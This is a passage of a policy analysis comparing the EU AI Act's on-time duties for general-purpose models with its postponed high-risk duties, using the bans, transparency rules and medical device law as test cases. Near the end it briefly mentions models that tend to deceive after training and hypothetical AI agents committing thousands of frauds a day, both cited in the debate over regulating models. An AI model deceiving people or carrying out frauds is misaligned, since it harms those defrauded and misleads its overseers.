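The office has set up some ways to receive information without going through a provider's management. People who work with a model provider can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Firms that build on a model have a separate complaint channel, which the maker of a hiring tool could use if it cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model. If the complaint leads to a formal case, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing it. The general complaint tool covers only AI systems that the office supervises. By the Commission's description,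 a newspaper that wants to report a missing training summary has no dedicated channel, although it can still write to the office.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for 126 days. Christoph compares this period with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that act, against X, within months, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would roughly match that pace. However, the model providers had already been subject to their duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

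## Explanations for the difference in pace, and cases that test them

In the autumn of 2026 the Commission was already questioning model providers, while the high-risk duties were still more than a year from starting. The gap is hard to explain because the two sets of duties differ in so many ways. Model providers are fewer, a single office supervises them, a code spells out their duties, the largest already had safety policies, and none needs a CE marking to release a model. Any of these differences, or politics, could be the reason.

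Other duties combine these features differently, so they can be used to test the explanations. The Act's bans, like its high-risk rules, concern uses of AI, but the bans applied on schedule. Its transparency rules bind very many firms and mostly started on time. Legislators have repeatedly postponed the EU's medical device law, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Five explanations and what they predict

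A regulator can deal with a dozen companies more easily than with thousands. According to Soder and Prović, the Code of Practice's drafters meant its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on uses of AI can be more onerous than rules on models because they reach more activities and more kinds of company. If numbers explain the difference in pace, a duty that binds thousands of firms and relies on 27 national systems should start late, regardless of what firms must do to comply.

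Another explanation is how the technical detail is written. Soder and Prović note that standards would traditionally have supplied it for models too, but that writing them can take years, and the model duties were due to start in August 2025. The AI Office instead organised a code, whose independent chairs could settle a disagreement by choosing a wording, whereas a standards committee has to find consensus. The committee can also take fewer shortcuts, because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, expects their development to respect the rule of law. When CEN and CENELEC sped up their procedure anyway, several committee members warned of "serious unintended consequences", CMS reports. If this explanation is right, a duty set out in a code should start roughly on time even if it binds many firms, and a duty that waits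 for standards should be late even if it binds few. Prović works at the AI Office and so may not be impartial about the Code, but the dates support the claim about speed.

Drafters also work faster when companies already do much of what a rule requires. Soder and Prović point out that the framework required by the Code mirrors safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, and that international agreements had converged on similar principles. The high-risk standards, by contrast, have to cover hiring tools, lifts and border checks. The Commission's research centre wants a few requirements that apply across all sectors yet take account of context. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how the Act's standards treat robustness, calls this "a hardly feasible ambition". Robustness in a hiring tool might mean that reformatting a CV does not change the applicant's rank, while in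 a lift it might mean that the door sensor works in poor light. If established practice explains the difference in pace, a law for a single sector with decades of experience should run to schedule.

The model duties may also have started sooner because they require less before a product goes on sale. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the model rules as a late addition that sets only a "bare minimum standard of protection" and leaves much of the content to guidance. The maker of a hiring tool, by contrast, must complete a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking before the first sale. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and argues that the 2026 law provided more time without correcting this. If this is the cause, we would expect legislators to postpone duties that make a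 sale depend on a procedure firms cannot readily complete, and to let other duties begin even when details are missing.

Politics may have mattered more than any feature of the rules. Raposo notes that the language around the 2026 law was about "simplification", "burden reduction" and Europe's competitiveness. The high-risk rules affect banks, insurers, device makers and employers in every member state, and these firms probably have more influence on national governments than a few mostly American model developers. If this explanation is right, postponements should occur where firms lobbied for them.

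But the model duties were under pressure too. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, March 2025) said that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate on the Code. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) also put the Code at the centre of "heated discussions". The chief executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted to pause both sets of duties, so pressure alone cannot explain why only one set was delayed.

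### The banned practices

The Act's first eight bans applied from 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. They cover uses such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and they bind anyone who sells or uses such a system in the EU. The bans started on time even though the Commission published its guidelines on them that same month, giving firms at most a day with the guidelines beforehand.

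Enforcement was much slower. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026 and adds that governments were still designating their authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025. The Act's timetable probably explains the difference, because the provisions on penalties started in August 2025 and the chapter on market surveillance a year later. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for the bans' first eighteen months no authority had all the powers it needed to build a case under the Act.

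When the Commission asked member states in 2025 whether the list of bans needed changing, most saw no need, and they repeatedly said they had little practical experience to judge by. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government has since gained some, completing its first inspections for banned practices by September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The agency may have included telemarketing among the sectors it inspected because of the ban on emotion recognition at work, since a call centre could use such software to monitor its staff. The inspections ended about nineteen months after the bans began, but within two months of when the Commission says enforcement could start.

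The law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. This ninth ban applied from 2 December 2026, 128 days after the law entered into force, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms. Help Net Security remarked on the contrast when the Commission's enforcement began in August. The same legislators delayed one group of rules about uses and hurried another in the same negotiation, so rules about uses are not inherently slow to take effect.

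Bans are simpler to start because a firm complies by not doing something. It needs no data audit, test method or declaration of conformity. Their edges can still be unclear. The European Commission's report discusses chatbots that offer mental health support. Such a chatbot may be:

- a medical device, if its maker presents it as a treatment for a condition;
- a banned system, if it manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways;
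- a high-risk system, if it recognises emotions;
- otherwise, in most cases, a system that only has to tell users they are talking to AI.

A maker of such chatbots may need legal advice on whether a ban applies, but most firms can easily tell that none applies to them. It is harder for firms to tell whether the high-risk list might cover them. In a consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and around 20% wanted changes such as new entries on the high-risk list. This is only weak evidence that the high-risk list is less settled, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

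### The transparency duties

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI chatbot. Firms must label deepfakes, and providers must put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate. AI-written text about matters of public interest must also be labelled, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties can apply to any newspaper, advertising agency or town council that publishes such content, and there are far more of these organisations than there are developers of general-purpose models.

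The AI Office again organised a code. It began selecting chairs in October 2025 and set up two working groups, one for providers and one for deployers, according to the European Commission. The finished text came out on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The work took about eight months. Firms had the code for 53 days before the duties applied, compared with 23 days for the code on general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines were slower, and it still listed them as a draft two days before the duties began.

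About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and recent companies. By 18 November, the European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories. 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The list includes Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and Meta, which refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Amazon and xAI are not on it. The total includes seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann and seven of Universal Media, so the number of independent organisations is somewhat lower.

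Even 266 signatories are a tiny share of the organisations that Article 50 covers. The others must satisfy an authority that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them case by case. The number of signatories is therefore a better measure of the code's reach among interested firms than of how many deepfakes carry a label.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that providers of generative systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. This grace period was two months shorter than the Commission had proposed. If industry pressure had determined the deadlines in 2026, the period would probably have grown during the negotiations.

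Supervision was not ready either. The AI Office, the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, share responsibility for Article 50, and the Danish government was still deciding who would do the national part. The duties started anyway. A deployer can comply without waiting for an authority, for instance by labelling content with one of the icons the EU supplies. Marking a generator's output is technically harder, and that duty received extra time.

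### The medical device law

In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter regulation on medical devices, known as the MDR, and a companion regulation on diagnostic tests, the IVDR. A notified body must certify many of these products before sale, and the new laws required the notified bodies themselves to obtain fresh designations. Legislators have changed the dates several times:

| Year of change | What moved | New date |
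|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Start of the MDR, originally 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
| 2022 | End of the transition for diagnostic tests | 26 May 2025 to 26 May 2027, depending on risk |
| 2023 | End of the transition for older medical devices, previously 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on risk |

The dates for 2023 come from the Dutch health inspectorate, IGJ. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the first change. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, EU health commissioner Stella Kyriakides cited the pandemic again when she asked for the 2023 extension, along with shortages of raw materials after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and too few notified bodies.

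The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices was severe. According to the European Union's proposal for the 2023 extension, 36 had been designated, and each designation had taken 842 days on average. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates under the new law, and the bodies had issued 1,990. Under the old rules, 21,376 certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024. The bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by the end of that period. Without an extension, manufacturers would have had to stop selling many devices that hospitals were using. Many manufacturers were also unprepared, which contributed to the backlog.

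AI in medical devices could face the same problem. If designation under the AI Act also took 842 days, an assessor would have had to apply by 13 April 2026 to be ready when the duties for Annex I systems begin on 2 August 2028. Legislators adopted the rules for joint applications and the temporary powers for existing assessors three months after that April date. Those measures should speed up the process, and assessors that already know medical software have some of the expertise they need, but the schedule is still tight.

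Delay may well be a common risk for laws that require assessors to be approved before they can approve products. But one law, chosen because it was late, is not enough to show that delay is typical. A proper test would also include product laws that started on time. The comparison also explains only part of the AI Act's delay. Most Annex III systems need no notified body, and for a hiring tool, for example, the main thing missing was the standards. Yet legislators postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, compared with 12 for Annex I systems.

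The 2023 proposal was also narrower than the 2026 postponement of the AI Act. The MDR already applied to new devices, and the proposal gave extra time only to older devices that were safe and whose manufacturers had already taken steps towards the new rules. The riskiest of these got the earlier deadline. The AI Act's postponement covers every provider of a high-risk system, including those that had done nothing to prepare.

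### How the explanations fare

| Explanation | Bans | Transparency duties | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms and one supervisor | Does not fit: many firms and supervisors, on time | Does not fit: many firms and supervisors, mostly on time | Fits: many firms and assessors, late |
| Codes are faster than standards | Little test: a firm can obey without either | Fits: code ready before the start | Little test: the shortage was of assessors |
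| Existing practice, few sectors | Does not fit: many sectors, on time | Partly: many sectors, but similar tasks in each | Does not fit: one experienced sector, late |
| Less to do before sale | Fits | Mostly fits | Fits |
| Political pressure | Partly: a new ban came quickly | Partly: a short transition only | Partly: fear of shortages |

The number of firms does not explain the start dates well. It may better explain the pace of supervision, since the AI Office acted within weeks of gaining its powers, while most governments had not yet completed their appointments. But Denmark's inspections suggest that a national authority can also move quickly once it exists. The model duties apply to more companies than the 5 to 15 that the safety chapter's drafters had in mind.

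The second code supports the view that codes are faster than standards, because it arrived in time for a much larger group of firms. But control by the regulator is not enough to ensure speed. The Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk classification even though it did not need a committee's consensus to write them, so some subjects are slow regardless of who drafts the text.

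JTC 21's work partly supports the explanation based on existing practice, since it finished its standard on quality management, a familiar subject, well before those on bias and data. But the medical device industry had worked under EU directives since the early 1990s, and its new law was still late. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice also counts against the explanation. Soder and Prović describe it as the exception to the international consensus, yet it came out on the same day as the rest of the Code. Experience seems to affect the order in which documents appear more than whether legislators postpone a law.

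The explanation that best fits all three cases is the difference in what firms must do before sale. A missing standard or assessor causes the most trouble when a product can't legally be sold without a procedure that depends on it, because legislators must then either block products or postpone the date. They could let the duties for general-purpose models begin when the Code was only weeks old, and no firm had to withdraw a product.

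This explanation also has limits. A company with a systemic-risk model has a good deal to do by the time of release, including testing the model and reporting to the AI Office. Unlike a device manufacturer, it doesn't need a certificate from an outside body. The maker of a hiring tool doesn't need one either, and could legally have assessed its own tool in August 2026 even with no standards in place. Such firms were held back by cost and legal risk, which are weaker reasons for delay than the expiry of thousands of medical certificates.

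Political pressure can partly explain every case, because one can always say afterwards that the stronger side won. More specific versions of the claim can be proved wrong. The standards missed their first deadline in April 2025, three months before the chief executives' letter, so the letter cannot have caused that delay. Raposo finds the changes in the 2026 law "more cosmetic than real", which suggests that industry gained time more than relief from the duties. Lobbying probably helped turn the delay in the standards into a postponement of the duties, but it does not explain why the standards were late.

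The most plausible explanation for the slower pace of the high-risk duties is that the standards were late and firms must meet the duties before they can sell. Either problem alone would have been easier to manage. The duties for general-purpose models started on time even though those models have no harmonised standards. If the high-risk standards had been ready in April 2025, firms would have had more than a year to carry out their conformity assessments.

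### The objection that there are too few cases

Two sets of duties in one law are very little evidence for a general rule. They differ in at least five ways, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. Adding three cases helps less than it seems to, because the bans and the transparency duties come from the same law and the same Commission. The AI Office also began the second code just after organising the first, and had presumably learned from it. All three cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, which makes it easy to find a pattern.

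Five cases are enough to disprove simple claims, but not to work out how many months of the delay each cause contributed. One ban that starts on time refutes the idea that rules about uses always come late, and the transparency duties refute the idea that rules for many firms always do.

A better test may come if the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models, because the drafting procedure would change while the firms and the supervisor stayed the same. If those standards then took three years, that would be good evidence that the procedure itself is slow. Similarly, if the Commission wrote common specifications on bias, we could see whether a different author can finish the same task sooner.

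### Regulating models or regulating uses

Since before the high-risk delay, scholars have argued about whether the law should attach duties to models or to their uses, and much of the argument is about which duties are practical to administer. In support of duties on models, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, and that a model's users generally cannot detect or correct them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a system that punishes misuse, the police must respond to each fraud, and the developer of the model behind them may face no consequences.

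CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that thresholds based on training computation also spare small developers and are directly linked to the underlying hardware. A regulator can therefore find the companies it is meant to supervise. But CSET doubts that computation alone will work as a threshold in the longer term, because new development methods may use less of it or use it differently.

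Ball and Ramakrishnan make that objection most strongly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, partly because it spent time reasoning before it answered. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a Californian bill of that year. They also list questions that anyone defining training computation must answer: whether to count computation used to generate synthetic data, to run failed experiments, or to continue learning after release. The Commission answered the first two in its guidelines eleven days after their paper appeared, so such questions can have workable answers. But the answers need revising as methods change, and the EU has been slow to revise its thresholds.

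CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, adds that the thresholds depart from the Act's original technological neutrality, and asks whether training computation is a sufficient, or even a necessary, sign of risk. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a threshold based directly on dangerous properties would have a worse defect, because developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

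The argument for regulating uses, or at least whole systems, is that a model's risks depend on the tools it can use and the context it operates in. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), testing a system before release for every tool and context it might encounter is practically impossible, since some of those tools do not exist yet. The piece recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use instead. A rule based on computation would also miss a small, purpose-built hiring program that rejects applicants unfairly.

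The scope of rules on uses is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. They argue that because the bill covered small steps towards a decision, a business might have needed an assessment to post a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it, or to draft a job description with a language model. The Commission's draft guidelines partly avoid the problem with job descriptions by exempting software that only writes up a recruiter's own list of requirements.

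A law that regulates both models and systems must also define the boundary between them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary leads to misplaced duties, duplicated work and gaps in enforcement. It proposes counting only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model. This is awkward in practice. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, also describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model. If those filters fail, the company and the AI Office first have to work out which set of duties applies.

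Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid both definitions by regulating the company. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Officials without technical training could check such a figure, and it would change more slowly than the models do. The proposal is for the United States, where they count five to ten frontier developers. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the proposal. The EU already goes some way in this direction. Computation determines which companies have the systemic-risk duties, but the Code's provisions then concern the whole organisation.

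A spending threshold would not help with the high-risk duties. The firm that makes the hiring tool would spend far less than the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly leave out systems that perform narrow tasks, such as processing insurance claims.
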